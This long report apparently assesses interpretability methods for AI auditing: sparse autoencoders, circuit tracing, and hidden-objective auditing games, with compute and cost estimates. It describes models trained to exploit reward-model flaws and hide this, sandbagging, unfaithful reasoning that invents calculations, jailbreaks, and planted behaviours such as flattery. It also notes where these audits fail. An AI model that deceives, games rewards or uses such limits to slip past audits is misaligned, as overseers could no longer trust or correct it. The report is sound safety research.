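A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can help evaluators who don't know what to look for. It learns thousands or millions of features from a model's activations without labels, and researchers work out afterwards what each feature responds to. This takes a lot of computation up front, because someone has to run billions of tokens through the model and train the SAE on the resulting activations before evaluators can use it.

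### How an SAE breaks activations into features

Single activations are hard to interpret because each one tends to respond to many unrelated things. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) explain in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* that a model can represent more concepts than it has activations by spreading each concept over many of them. Each concept then has its own direction, which is a particular pattern across all the activations. An SAE tries to recover these directions by assuming that the activations for each token are roughly the sum of a few directions.

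The first half of an SAE, the encoder, turns the activations x into a list of feature strengths z:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

The second half, the decoder, uses those strengths to build an approximation of x:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

In the example model, x has 16,384 numbers. W_enc has one row of weights per feature, and each row scores x as a linear probe would, except that no labels specify what it should detect. The sparsity rule σ then sets most of the scores to zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, so the decoder multiplies each of the few active directions by its strength and adds the results. The two b terms are constants.

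There are two common sparsity rules. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), who trained SAEs at OpenAI for *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used TopK, which keeps the k highest scores for each token. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), who trained theirs at Google DeepMind for *Gemma Scope*, used JumpReLU. It gives each feature its own learned threshold and keeps any score above it, so some tokens can have more active features than others. During training, the JumpReLU version minimises

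‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is the number of active features, weighted by λ. TopK needs only the first part because k already fixes how many features are active.

An SAE limits how many features can be active at once, because otherwise it could copy the activations without separating anything. Under this limit, it reconstructs the activations best when its features match patterns that recur in text. Some of the features Gao and colleagues found in GPT-4 respond to the same concept in several languages, and others respond to technical ideas such as algebraic rings.

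### Recording and training

The first step is to run text through the model and save the activations at one layer. This takes considerable engineering because the software that runs large models merges unrelated requests into one batch, cuts long documents into pieces and spreads each layer over several GPUs. In *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes how it modified one of these programs to copy activations out without slowing the model, and then had to work out which token of which document each activation belonged to. An institute couldn't count on adapting a developer's private software within a few days, so the developer would need to have the recording system ready.

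An SAE has only two layers of weights, so each training step is quick and the processors can sit idle until more data arrives. To supply data fast enough for a single SAE on the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, Google had to read more than a gigabyte per second from disk.

Features can also "die", or stop responding to anything. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% die when they took no precautions. They fixed most of this by initializing each feature's encoder row and decoder column to point in the same direction, and by adding a second loss that trains dead features to predict the error the live ones leave. In their largest SAE, 7% of features were dead. An institute that doesn't notice dead features until the end of training may have to start again.

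### How large SAEs have become

In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI both trained very large SAEs on their own models. Anthropic's SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, but only 12 million were alive, according to Gao and colleagues. OpenAI trained its SAE for GPT-4, which had 16 million features, on 40 billion tokens. It had to split the SAE into 512 parts to do this, and didn't have enough compute to keep training until the SAE stopped improving.

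Even that SAE lost a lot of information. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the SAE's approximation, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on a more lenient scale, where 0% means as much damage as setting the whole layer to zero. A developer could truthfully report either number, so an institute that receives a ready-made SAE should ask how the developer measured its quality.

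Lieberum and colleagues worked on smaller models but covered every layer of two of them. They trained more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total, stored about 20 pebibytes (22 petabytes) of activations, and used over 20% of the computing used to train GPT-3. That is roughly 44,000 GPU-hours on the processors in the running example, by the 6 × parameters × tokens rule. Google DeepMind (2024) put the project's computing at about 15% of that used to train Gemma 2 9B.

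Training a single SAE took far less. Eight of Google's older TPUv3 chips processed a batch of 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds for an SAE with 131,072 features. At that speed, training on the 8 billion tokens used for SAEs of this size takes about 24 hours once the activations are on disk.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters, using as many as a million features at selected layers. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that this involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, and believed the result was the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab.

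Goodfire has trained SAEs on much larger open models. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* announced two for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and the company later trained one on Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion. For the Kimi SAE, Goodfire recorded one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens, about 33 terabytes after compression. Each group of eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second, so ten groups finished in six hours, using about 480 GPU-hours. Goodfire has not said how many features the SAE has, so how much compute its training took is unknown. But the recording shows that a model's size alone need not rule out training an SAE within a short testing window.

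### Two sizes for the example model

An SAE has about 2 × features × activations weights, because the encoder and the decoder each need one for every pair. An SAE as large as the one for GPT-4 would therefore have

2 × 16,000,000 × 16,384 ≈ 5.24 × 10^11 weights

on the example model, about five times the model's own active parameters. Training it on 40 billion tokens takes

6 × 5.24 × 10^11 × 4 × 10^10 ≈ 1.26 × 10^23 operations

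or 87,000 GPU-hours. The table compares it with an SAE with 131,072 features. Both use one layer.

| | Small SAE | Large SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 131,072 | 16 million |
| Tokens | 4 billion | 40 billion |
| Weights | 4.3 billion | 524 billion |
| Recording | 556 GPU-hours | 5,600 GPU-hours |
| Dense training | 72 GPU-hours | 87,000 GPU-hours |
| Total | About 630 GPU-hours | About 93,000 GPU-hours |
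| Elapsed time | 10 hours on 64 GPUs | 4 days on 1,000 GPUs |
| Stored activations | 131 terabytes | 1.3 petabytes |

If a GPU-hour costs $3, the small SAE costs about $1,900 and the large one about $280,000, or nearly 3% of US CAISI's annual budget.

Faster software could greatly shorten training for the large SAE. The table assumes dense training, which does every multiplication in full even though almost all the feature strengths are zero. Sparse kernels are GPU programs that skip most of the zeros. Only the first of the six large multiplications in a training step, which scores every feature, has to be done in full, so Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse kernels could reduce the computation by up to a factor of six. The full sixfold reduction would cut training to about 14,600 GPU-hours and the total to about 20,000, or 20 hours on 1,000 GPUs. However, the large SAE may need more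 tokens than the table assumes. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to finish training an SAE on GPT-4 grew roughly as the number of features to the power 0.65. At that rate, the large SAE would need about 23 times as many tokens as the small one, and the table includes only ten times as many.

For the small SAE, recording accounts for almost nine-tenths of the computing, so sparse kernels save little. Choosing a middle layer helps more, because the model doesn't have to run the layers after it. Stopping halfway cuts recording to about 280 GPU-hours and the total to about 350.

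The recording estimate is plausible but may be too low. The example assumes 2,000 tokens per second on each GPU, close to the 1,750 Goodfire achieved with Kimi K2 Thinking. But Kimi is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, so a model with 100 billion active parameters might be slower. At a third of the assumed speed, recording would take 26 hours on 64 GPUs. That would fit within a week but take more than a third of a three-day window.

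Storage could be harder to arrange than computing power. Unlike a probe that averages over a transcript, an SAE needs separate activations for every token. Transferring 131 terabytes of activations over a connection of 10 gigabits per second would take 29 hours, so they would probably have to stay with the developer. The disks also have to be fast, because 64 GPUs would need to read 33 gigabytes per second to train the small SAE in just over an hour. Eight GPUs could train it overnight, reading only 4 gigabytes per second.

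Lieberum and colleagues say that training the SAE while the model reads the text, which avoids storing activations, makes sense when the settings are known in advance. They stored theirs because they wanted to try many settings, and because keeping the data for 10 to 100 days usually cost at most a tenth as much as generating it again. In the example, a second SAE takes 72 GPU-hours from stored activations, but about 630 if the model has to reread the text. An institute that didn't store activations would be relying on its first choice of settings being right.

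An SAE with 131,072 features may be too small for a frontier model. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends SAEs with about 262,000 features to most people who want to study a model's behaviour, and suggests that 16,000 or 65,000 may also be useful. But those SAEs are for models with at most 27 billion parameters, and Gao and colleagues found that larger models need more features to reach the same reconstruction error. A small SAE may also merge concepts that a larger one would separate, or miss them.

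The training text matters too. OpenAI trained its SAEs on passages of only 64 tokens, and both research groups found that activations tended to become harder to reconstruct later in a passage. Software agents' transcripts can be thousands of times longer. An institute that wants to study agents should include agent transcripts in its SAE's training text, and it could collect them before the testing window opens.

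A small SAE would therefore fit an institute's computing budget if the developer let the institute record activations and lent it 64 GPUs, but the work would take up most of a three-day window. If everything worked, the team could set up the recording on the first day, train overnight, label and check features on the second day and use them on the third. If the training run failed, the team would have no features to use.

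### Labelling features and checking the labels

A newly trained SAE's features are numbered but unlabeled. To label one, software collects the passages in which it is most active, and a language model describes what they have in common. The description is often too broad. A feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop" might get the label "stop", which fits every passage the language model was given but also many in which the feature is inactive.

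Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) give another example in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*. One Gemma 2 feature was first labeled as responding to expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting. Further tests suggested that it responded to informal French, which the passages happened to be written in. An error like this could easily mislead an institute looking for signs that a model has detected that it is being tested.

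The usual check is to give a language model the label and a shuffled set of passages, and ask it to pick out those in which the feature is active. McDougall and colleagues used a version of this test. The set needs to include passages in which the feature is inactive, because they expose labels that are too broad. An evaluator can also steer the model by strengthening the feature. When Marin-Llobet and Ferrando strengthened a feature for Spanish, Gemma 2 changed its recommended holiday destination from Italy to "España".

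Their software, InterpAgent, repeatedly writes test passages, checks a label against the feature's real activations and revises it. With GPT-4o mini, the cost per feature was:

| Method | Calls to the language model | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass label | 1 | 7.4 seconds | $0.0002 |
| Repeated testing and revision | 13 | 176 seconds | $0.0061 |

At these prices, labelling all 131,072 features of the small SAE would cost about $26 in one pass or $800 with revision. Labelling the large SAE's 16 million features would cost about $3,200 in one pass or $98,000 with revision. The paper projects that revision with a stronger model, GPT-5.4, would cost $0.124 per feature, or about $16,000 for the small SAE and $2 million for the large one. The GPT-5.4 figures may be too low, since the same projection puts the cost of GPT-4o mini at about a third of its measured value.

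It is unclear how much revision improves the labels. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, a revised label scored best for 79% of features, and with Claude 4 Sonnet for 83%. But each original label competed against up to four revisions, and if all five were equally good, a revision would still win 80% of the time. With GPT-4o mini, revisions won only 64% of the time, so the original did better than an average revision. These figures are roughly what chance would produce, though Marin-Llobet and Ferrando present them as a consistent improvement. The better argument for revision is that it tests each label against new passages and can show when no single description fits.

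Revising every label for the small SAE would take almost three days even with 100 copies of the software running at once. An institute would do better to label only the features that stand out in its own transcripts. With 20 copies running, it could revise 500 labels in about 75 minutes for $3. A specialist spending two minutes on each feature would then need 17 hours to review them, so staff time would limit the work far more than money would.

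### Using an old SAE on a new checkpoint

A developer could do most of this work months before release if an SAE trained on an early version of the model still worked on the final one. The best public evidence comes from base models, which are trained only to predict text, and the instruction-tuned models that developers make by further training base models to answer users.

Lieberum and colleagues had the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B write 1,024 replies, then replaced its activations with SAE reconstructions. SAEs trained on the base model were noticeably worse at reconstructing the activations than SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned version, but they harmed the model's predictions only slightly more. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses its existing features, and adds some new ones that have little effect on the next token.

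If that is right, an old SAE may work well on ordinary text and still fail at the task an institute needs it for. A tendency to recognise tests, or a goal acquired late in training, could depend on one of the new features. The old SAE would lack that feature, but its average error would barely change because the feature rarely affects ordinary text.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando found their Spanish feature in the base version of a smaller Gemma 2 model, and strengthening it had a similar effect on the instruction-tuned version. They also found a direction in the base model that suppressed a refusal to a dangerous request when they reversed it in the tuned model. But the base model had presumably learned about Spanish and dangerous subjects before instruction tuning, so these tests provide little evidence about concepts that appear only during later training. Current reasoning models also go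 through much more of that training than Gemma 2 did.

A compromise is to update the old SAE. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues started with the SAEs for each base model and continued training them on replies from the instruction-tuned version. This was faster than starting again and made it easier to compare features before and after tuning. If an update needs a tenth of the original tokens, the small SAE in the example would take 63 GPU-hours, or about an hour on 64 GPUs. The large one would take 9,300 GPU-hours, or just over nine hours on 1,000 GPUs. Even the large SAE could then be ready within a three-day window if the developer had already trained the original and could spare the GPUs.

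Before using an inherited SAE, an institute should measure its reconstruction error on the final checkpoint, using both ordinary conversations and the institute's own test transcripts. Lieberum and colleagues tested theirs on about 2 million tokens, which the example model can process in 17 GPU-minutes. If the error has risen mainly on the test transcripts, the model may have learned something relevant to them that the SAE can't represent. The institute should also recheck some feature labels, since a feature's meaning may have shifted.

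A developer that trains a new base model from scratch can't reuse the old SAE, just as it couldn't reuse an old probe. But if several releases share a base model, the developer could do the large training run once and then update the SAE for each release.

### Known questions and unknown ones

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that SAEs did worse than linear probes, a result Feldhus and Kopf cite in their survey. This is not very surprising, since an SAE learns features that reconstruct activations in general, and its reconstruction loses some information. A probe is therefore the better choice for an institute with good labels for its question.

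OpenAI's earlier results were more favourable to SAEs, but the comparison was easier. For each of 61 known properties, such as the sentiment of a review, Gao and colleagues looked for the single SAE feature that best predicted it. These features did better than the best single activations, but a linear probe is a much stronger baseline because it can combine all the activations.

Defenders reply that SAEs are meant to discover concepts that nobody has thought to label. Feldhus and Kopf likewise criticise probes for relying on a fixed set of concepts. A tool can be poor at detecting known properties and still suggest unknown ones. But it is unclear whether SAEs find enough to justify their cost when a language model could read the transcripts and look for anything odd.

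McDougall and colleagues leave that open. Their list of unsolved problems includes finding tasks on which researchers can compare SAEs with simpler methods, including methods that need no access to the model's internals. They write that they are now more interested in using SAEs to explain strange behaviour than in designing new kinds of SAE. The misleading refusal feature in the sandbagging study is another reason for caution. Anthropic nevertheless uses SAEs to examine its own models before release, and auditors have used them in a timed search for a hidden objective.

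Discovery usually begins with a partial question. InterpAgent can search for features, but it needs groups of prompts that someone has already labelled, and its developers leave fully unsupervised discovery to future work. An institute could use the same approach to compare transcripts in which a model failed a biology test with transcripts in which it passed. It would need to know only which transcripts belong to which group, and could then use the SAE to look for other differences between them.

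The search itself is quick. The example model needs 25 GPU-minutes to process 3,000 transcripts, and scoring the small SAE's features adds about 2% to that. Scoring 16 million features takes more computation than running the model, but the whole job still takes about an hour and a half on one GPU.

Interpreting the results takes longer. When 131,072 features are tested at a threshold of one in a thousand, about 130 will appear to differ by chance. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando corrected for this, set a minimum difference, and had a language model screen the remaining candidates. For Arabic and Hebrew, only 6 of 3,394 candidates passed. If a surviving feature in the biology comparison were labelled "fictional scenarios", the institute could rewrite the questions to sound more or less fictional and see whether the model's score changed. That test doesn't require access to activations, so the institute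 could repeat it on a later checkpoint even if the SAE no longer worked.

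## Circuit tracing, which takes hours of expert work for each prompt

Circuit tracing tries to find which features led a model to its answer, one output at a time. An SAE can show only which features were active while the model read the question. Anthropic published the method in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how it works, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. Circuit tracing takes much more work than a probe, because someone has to train a substitute for a large part of the model and an expert then has to study each prompt.

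### Turning a model into a graph

In each layer of a language model, attention moves information between tokens, and then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each token separately. The units inside an MLP, called neurons, are hard to interpret for the same reason as other single activations, so circuit tracing starts by training a transcoder, a network that predicts an MLP's output from its input using a few active features. A transcoder's features describe a step of the computation, while an SAE's describe what the model represents at one point.

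Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If x_ℓ is the list of activations at layer ℓ, the feature strengths there are

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

and the predicted MLP output is

ŷ_ℓ = W_dec,1→ℓ a_1 + W_dec,2→ℓ a_2 + … + W_dec,ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

Training balances error against sparsity, as it does for an SAE, but sums the error over all layers. Letting features skip layers makes the results easier to read. When several layers reinforce the same concept, the cross-layer version can represent it as one feature instead of a near-copy in each layer.

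Researchers substitute the transcoder for all the MLPs to build a replacement model, which is a rough copy of the original. For an 18-layer research model, the copy's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of a set of fairly difficult prompts. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add the transcoder's errors back in as fixed amounts and reuse the original model's attention patterns. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, although it may compute that output differently.

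With attention fixed, the direct influence of an earlier feature s on a later feature t is a simple product:

influence = a_s × w_st

Here a_s is the strength of the earlier feature and w_st is the weight of the connection. If a "Texas" feature had a strength of 4 and a connection with weight 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", it would add 2 to that feature's total. An attribution graph contains all these influences for one prompt and one output token. Its nodes are the prompt tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate next tokens.

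Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so software prunes the graph. It scores each node by its influence on the output along every path. If A holds the direct influences, made positive and scaled so that each node's inputs add up to 1, the total is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix, A² covers paths of two steps, A³ covers paths of three, and so on. The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the connections. A researcher then labels the remaining features and groups those that play the same role into "supernodes".

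### From Dallas to Austin

In one published example, Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorised this answer or first worked out that Dallas is in Texas.

Lindsey and colleagues computed the graph for "Austin" and found groups of features for Dallas, Texas and capitals, along with groups that promote saying a capital and saying "Austin". The Dallas features activated the Texas features, which combined with the "say a capital" features to promote "Austin". The graph also had direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so Haiku seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step inference.

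The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested their account on Haiku itself. They inhibited one group of features at a time by setting it to a negative multiple of its original strength. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly changed the "say a capital" features, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they inhibited the "say a capital" features, Haiku gave answers that weren't capitals.

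They also traced the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of California features. When they inhibited the Texas features in the original prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This test is the most convincing, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce Sacramento. Ameisen and colleagues explain that their way of intervening almost guarantees that a feature's direct effects on neighbouring features will match the graph, so the informative results are the effects further along the chain and on the model's answer.

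The researchers also often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values, because setting them to zero did not change the output enough. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism, even when the features play the role that the graph suggests.

### The computing needed before the first prompt

Ameisen and colleagues estimated the compute needed to train cross-layer transcoders for two open models on H100 GPUs. The table also includes an estimate for the example model, which assumes 100 layers and a transcoder with as many features and training tokens as the largest one Anthropic trained for Haiku.

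| Model | Features | Training tokens | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | About 210 GPU-hours |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | About 3,844 GPU-hours |
| Example model | 30 million | 16 billion | About 1.7 million GPU-hours |

The cost rises quickly because a feature needs a separate set of output weights for each layer it can affect, or about half the layers on average. The number of weights is therefore roughly

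features × activations × (1 + layers / 2)

For the example model, that comes to 25 trillion weights. By the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, training would take about 2.4 × 10^24 operations, or 70 days on 1,000 GPUs. At $3 per GPU-hour, it would cost about $5 million, half of US CAISI's annual budget. Storing the inputs and outputs of every layer's MLP would take about 105 petabytes.

Sparse kernels could in principle reduce the training computation by a factor of up to half the number of layers, but Anthropic had not built them for this purpose. In the example, the full fiftyfold saving would reduce training to about 33,000 GPU-hours. Even then, as with a large SAE, the developer would have to finish training before an institute's testing window opened.

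Computing a graph takes little time by comparison. It requires one backward pass through the model for each active feature, and the largest Haiku transcoder had about 235 active features per token. A 50-token prompt would then have nearly 12,000 active features, and the example model could run the backward passes for them in about five GPU-minutes.

### What five specialists could explain

Most of the work on each question is human labour. Lindsey and colleagues write that an experienced researcher can often spot key mechanisms within ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one or two hours, but needs more time for tests. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) puts the work at "a few hours of human effort", even for prompts of only tens of words. The graphs gave the team satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

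If each prompt takes three hours and one in four yields a useful explanation, each useful explanation takes an average of 12 hours. Five specialists working eight-hour days could produce about 10 useful explanations in three days (120 hours of work) and about 67 in twenty days (800 hours).

The success rate of a quarter is Anthropic's informal estimate, for a model and tools its researchers knew well. The calculation assumes that "a few" hours means three, that failed attempts take as long as successful ones, and that the transcoder is ready at the start. The team size is also an assumption. The results change considerably if some of these assumptions are wrong.

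| Assumption | Hours per useful explanation | In three days | In twenty days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three hours per prompt, one success in four | 12 | 10 | 67 |
| As above, but the team abandons failures after half an hour | 4.5 | 27 | 178 |
| Three hours per prompt, one success in ten | 30 | 4 | 27 |

Many of an institute's prompts would probably be harder to trace than those in the two papers. Capability tests often use multiple-choice questions, which circuit tracing explains poorly because it takes attention patterns as given. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that responds to text following "(b)". The graph didn't show how the model had picked out 1945 as correct, because that step depended on attention patterns. An institute that wanted to know why a model chose a wrong answer could easily get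 an explanation that leaves out the same step.

Jailbreak prompts can also be hard to trace. When researchers gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software written with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, probably because the transcoder had seen little similar text. The researchers therefore couldn't trace why Haiku refused. Graphs also leave out inactive features by default, although a model's answer may depend on a normally active feature being suppressed.

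### Ten explained prompts and one alarming transcript

An institute would still learn little about how a model behaves in general from ten good explanations. Lindsey and colleagues call their cases "existence proofs", meaning that they show that a mechanism operates in certain contexts, but not how common it is. When writing rhyming couplets, for example, Haiku sometimes activated features for a line's final word before starting the line. They found such features in only about half of the poems they investigated, and couldn't tell whether the other poems involved no planning or the transcoder had missed it.

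If an institute traced ten randomly chosen prompts and found no deceptive mechanism, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. With 67 prompts, the upper limit would be about 4%. But the explained prompts wouldn't be a random sample, because the method works on only a minority of prompts, and deceptive computation might be concentrated in the rest.

Extending an explanation from one prompt to another is also difficult. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during" and looked for a feature active in all of them, but found none because the transcoder had divided the concept into more specific features. Two graphs can therefore contain different features even if the model does much the same thing on both prompts.

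Lindsey and colleagues warn that failing to find problems would be only very modest evidence of safety. Suppose an institute thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden mechanism, and tracing would reveal such a mechanism a quarter of the time. If tracing found nothing, the estimate would fall only to about 7.7%.

Circuit tracing is more useful when an institute already has a transcript it wants to explain. Lindsey and colleagues show how this might work with a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. When a user asked about top law schools, the model listed five and then often added an irrelevant reminder to call 911 or to vote. The researchers traced the start of the reminder and found that features representing the reward-model flaws contributed to it. Inhibiting those features cut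 the share of continuations mentioning 911 from 42% to 6%, and the share mentioning voting from 56% to zero.

An institute would find this harder, because the researchers knew which flaws the model had learned about and had trained a transcoder on that model. But the case shows that tracing can connect strange behaviour to a cause that isn't mentioned in the text, and that researchers can test the connection with an intervention.

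Circuit tracing can also help distinguish between explanations of a model's behaviour that have different consequences for safety. In one jailbreak, Haiku combined the initials of four words into "BOMB" and began giving instructions. Lindsey and colleagues found that it had assembled the letters separately, without first representing the whole word internally. This suggests that Haiku started answering because it had not recognised the request, rather than recognising it and complying anyway. The developer might then try to make the model better at detecting disguised requests.

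Circuit tracing can also help check a model's written reasoning. Anthropic gave Haiku a difficult calculation and a hint about the answer. The model's features showed that it worked backwards from the hint to invent an intermediate step, which its written reasoning presented as a real calculation. An evaluator could use the same technique to check one step of a suspicious chain of thought.

Each graph explains only one token, so the evaluator has to choose carefully which one to trace. Haiku's refusals usually start with "I", so that word was a good place to look for the decision to refuse. A dishonest report written by a software agent may have no such obvious token to trace. At Anthropic's success rate, an attempt on a single chosen token would fail three times out of four. Trying several tokens would improve the odds, but by less than if the attempts were independent, because the same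 missing features or attention patterns could make them all fail.

### Cheaper and more automatic tracing

Outside researchers can now use the method without building it from scratch, because Anthropic has released an open-source library developed by two of its research fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski. According to PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, the library computes and displays graphs and lets users change features, but it needs transcoders that someone has already trained. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations. An institute could use these resources to train specialists on small open models before it gets access to a new model. Lindsey and colleagues say their graph interface takes time to learn, so this practice would help.

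Automation has made the most progress on grouping features. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini describe each feature in a graph and sort the descriptions into supernodes. This cost about five cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with around 585 features. On 100 questions like the Dallas one, the software found a group for the intermediate state or country 97 times. Changing the strength of these groups changed the probability of the correct answer, as the two-step account predicts.

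The researchers also compared the software's groups with human ones on 15 graphs for Gemma 2 2B. A language model received a description of each group and had to pick out a feature of that group from ten options. It succeeded 81% of the time when the software had grouped the 50 most influential features, and 67% of the time with the human groups. This shows that the automated groups were coherent, but not that they explained the model's behaviour better than the human ones. On arithmetic, the automated labels were too coarse to capture a structure that earlier research had found.

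Patel and colleagues then tried searching without a particular question. Their software annotated 1,000 graphs from short Wikipedia passages, and another language model selected ten for people to review. Two of the ten were interesting. In one, features related to rivers were active before the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", although the passage had not mentioned water. Grouping all 1,000 graphs would cost about $50, at five cents each. An institute could screen its own prompts this way, but people would still have to check the selected graphs with interventions.

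If automation reduced the human work to one hour per prompt and the success rate stayed at a quarter, five specialists could produce 30 useful explanations instead of 10 in three days. This is optimistic, because grouping is only part of the work and automating it doesn't solve the problems with attention and error terms. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), by Birardi and Paulo, also aims to reduce labour, by grouping features according to how they respond to a set of related prompts.

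The one-time computation needed to train transcoders may be easier to reduce. Separate transcoders for each layer need far fewer weights per feature than cross-layer transcoders. With 30 million features and the same amount of text, they would take about 66,000 GPU-hours to train for the example model, one twenty-sixth of the time for cross-layer transcoders. But Ameisen and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders did at least as well for the same amount of computation, because they needed fewer features. The open library *CLT-Forge* (2026) makes cross-layer transcoders easier for other groups to train. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends tracing to a 4-billion-parameter model that also reads images, though human experts still had to work out the final circuits.

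Long inputs remain difficult because both the number of active features and the computation needed for each backward pass grow with the length of the prompt. A full graph for a 10,000-token transcript would need about 3,300 GPU-hours on the example model. Ameisen and colleagues describe a shortcut that follows only the most influential features. Stopping after 5,000 of them would reduce the computation to about seven GPU-hours. In 2025 Anthropic said that scaling to thousands of words would require improving both the method and how people make sense of the results.

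The most promising change for a government institute may be to trace the model's own neurons instead of training a transcoder. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this with Llama 3.1 8B, using software to group and describe the neurons, and repeated the analysis on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. The tests included harmful medical advice and questions about capitals. Neurons scored substantially worse than transcoder features on measures of interpretability in an earlier comparison by Anthropic, so an evaluator might learn less from each graph. But an institute with white-box access could start tracing on the first day, even if the developer had prepared nothing.

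## Finding a hidden objective against the clock, by human teams and software agents

Circuit tracing works best when an evaluator already has a suspicious output to explain. An evaluator looking for a hidden objective, a goal a model pursues without disclosing it, may have no such output and no idea what the objective is. Researchers have used auditing games, like the one UK AISI ran on sandbagging, to test how well people can search under these conditions. Since 2025 they have also tested software agents, language models that plan and run an investigation themselves. If agents can do this work, an institute with few interpretability specialists could audit more models in the time it has.

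### Three human teams out of four

The best-known game comes from Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025). The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who didn't know the objective investigated the model, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The model that gave the strange law-school answers in the circuit-tracing research had the same kind of objective.

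Four attempts on one model are too few to estimate how often such an audit would succeed. Even if the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 19% to 99%. The game also didn't isolate the contribution of interpretability, because searching the training data helped too. The SAE already existed when the investigation began, so training it took none of the teams' time.

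*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes how Anthropic later gave the same challenge to a software agent. The agent could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data by meaning. Anthropic found that both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to the agent's success. In one run, the interpretability tools led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by questioning the model. It still had to work out the objective behind this behavior.

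A government institute would probably not be allowed to search the training data. Even the highest level of access that Charnock and colleagues propose includes only a detailed breakdown of that data. The search may also have been unusually helpful in this game, because the researchers had planted the objective partly by training the model on documents about it. The training data of a model that acquired an objective by accident would probably contain no such documents.

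### One agent and many

A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts under what Anthropic considers realistic conditions. It tended to settle on an early idea and keep pursuing it. Anthropic then ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

Running more agents should help, but the arithmetic suggests that the combining step loses correct answers. If each run has a 13% chance of success, the chance that at least one of n independent runs succeeds is

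1 − 0.87^n

The chance that at least one run finds the correct answer is 43% for four runs and 75% for ten. A system that combines many runs but succeeds only 42% of the time has therefore probably missed some correct answers among the wrong ones. An institute could have a specialist read the agents' separate reports instead of relying on the combined one.

Anthropic built two other agents for narrower jobs. One takes a written description of a behaviour and designs a test for it. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel and looks for anything concerning. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person then had to review the many possibly worrying transcripts it produced.

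These success rates may be too high, since Anthropic used the hidden-objective game both to develop and to test the investigating agent. The agent also lost track of long investigations in ways a person wouldn't, so Anthropic cautions against assuming that the tools that help an agent most would also help human auditors most.

### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

AuditBench has many more targets. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally.

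The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Half of the models learned from 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents describing tests that had supposedly revealed the behaviour. At this stage, according to Sheshadri and colleagues, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of prompts designed to make them confess, and the conversation-trained models on about 9%.

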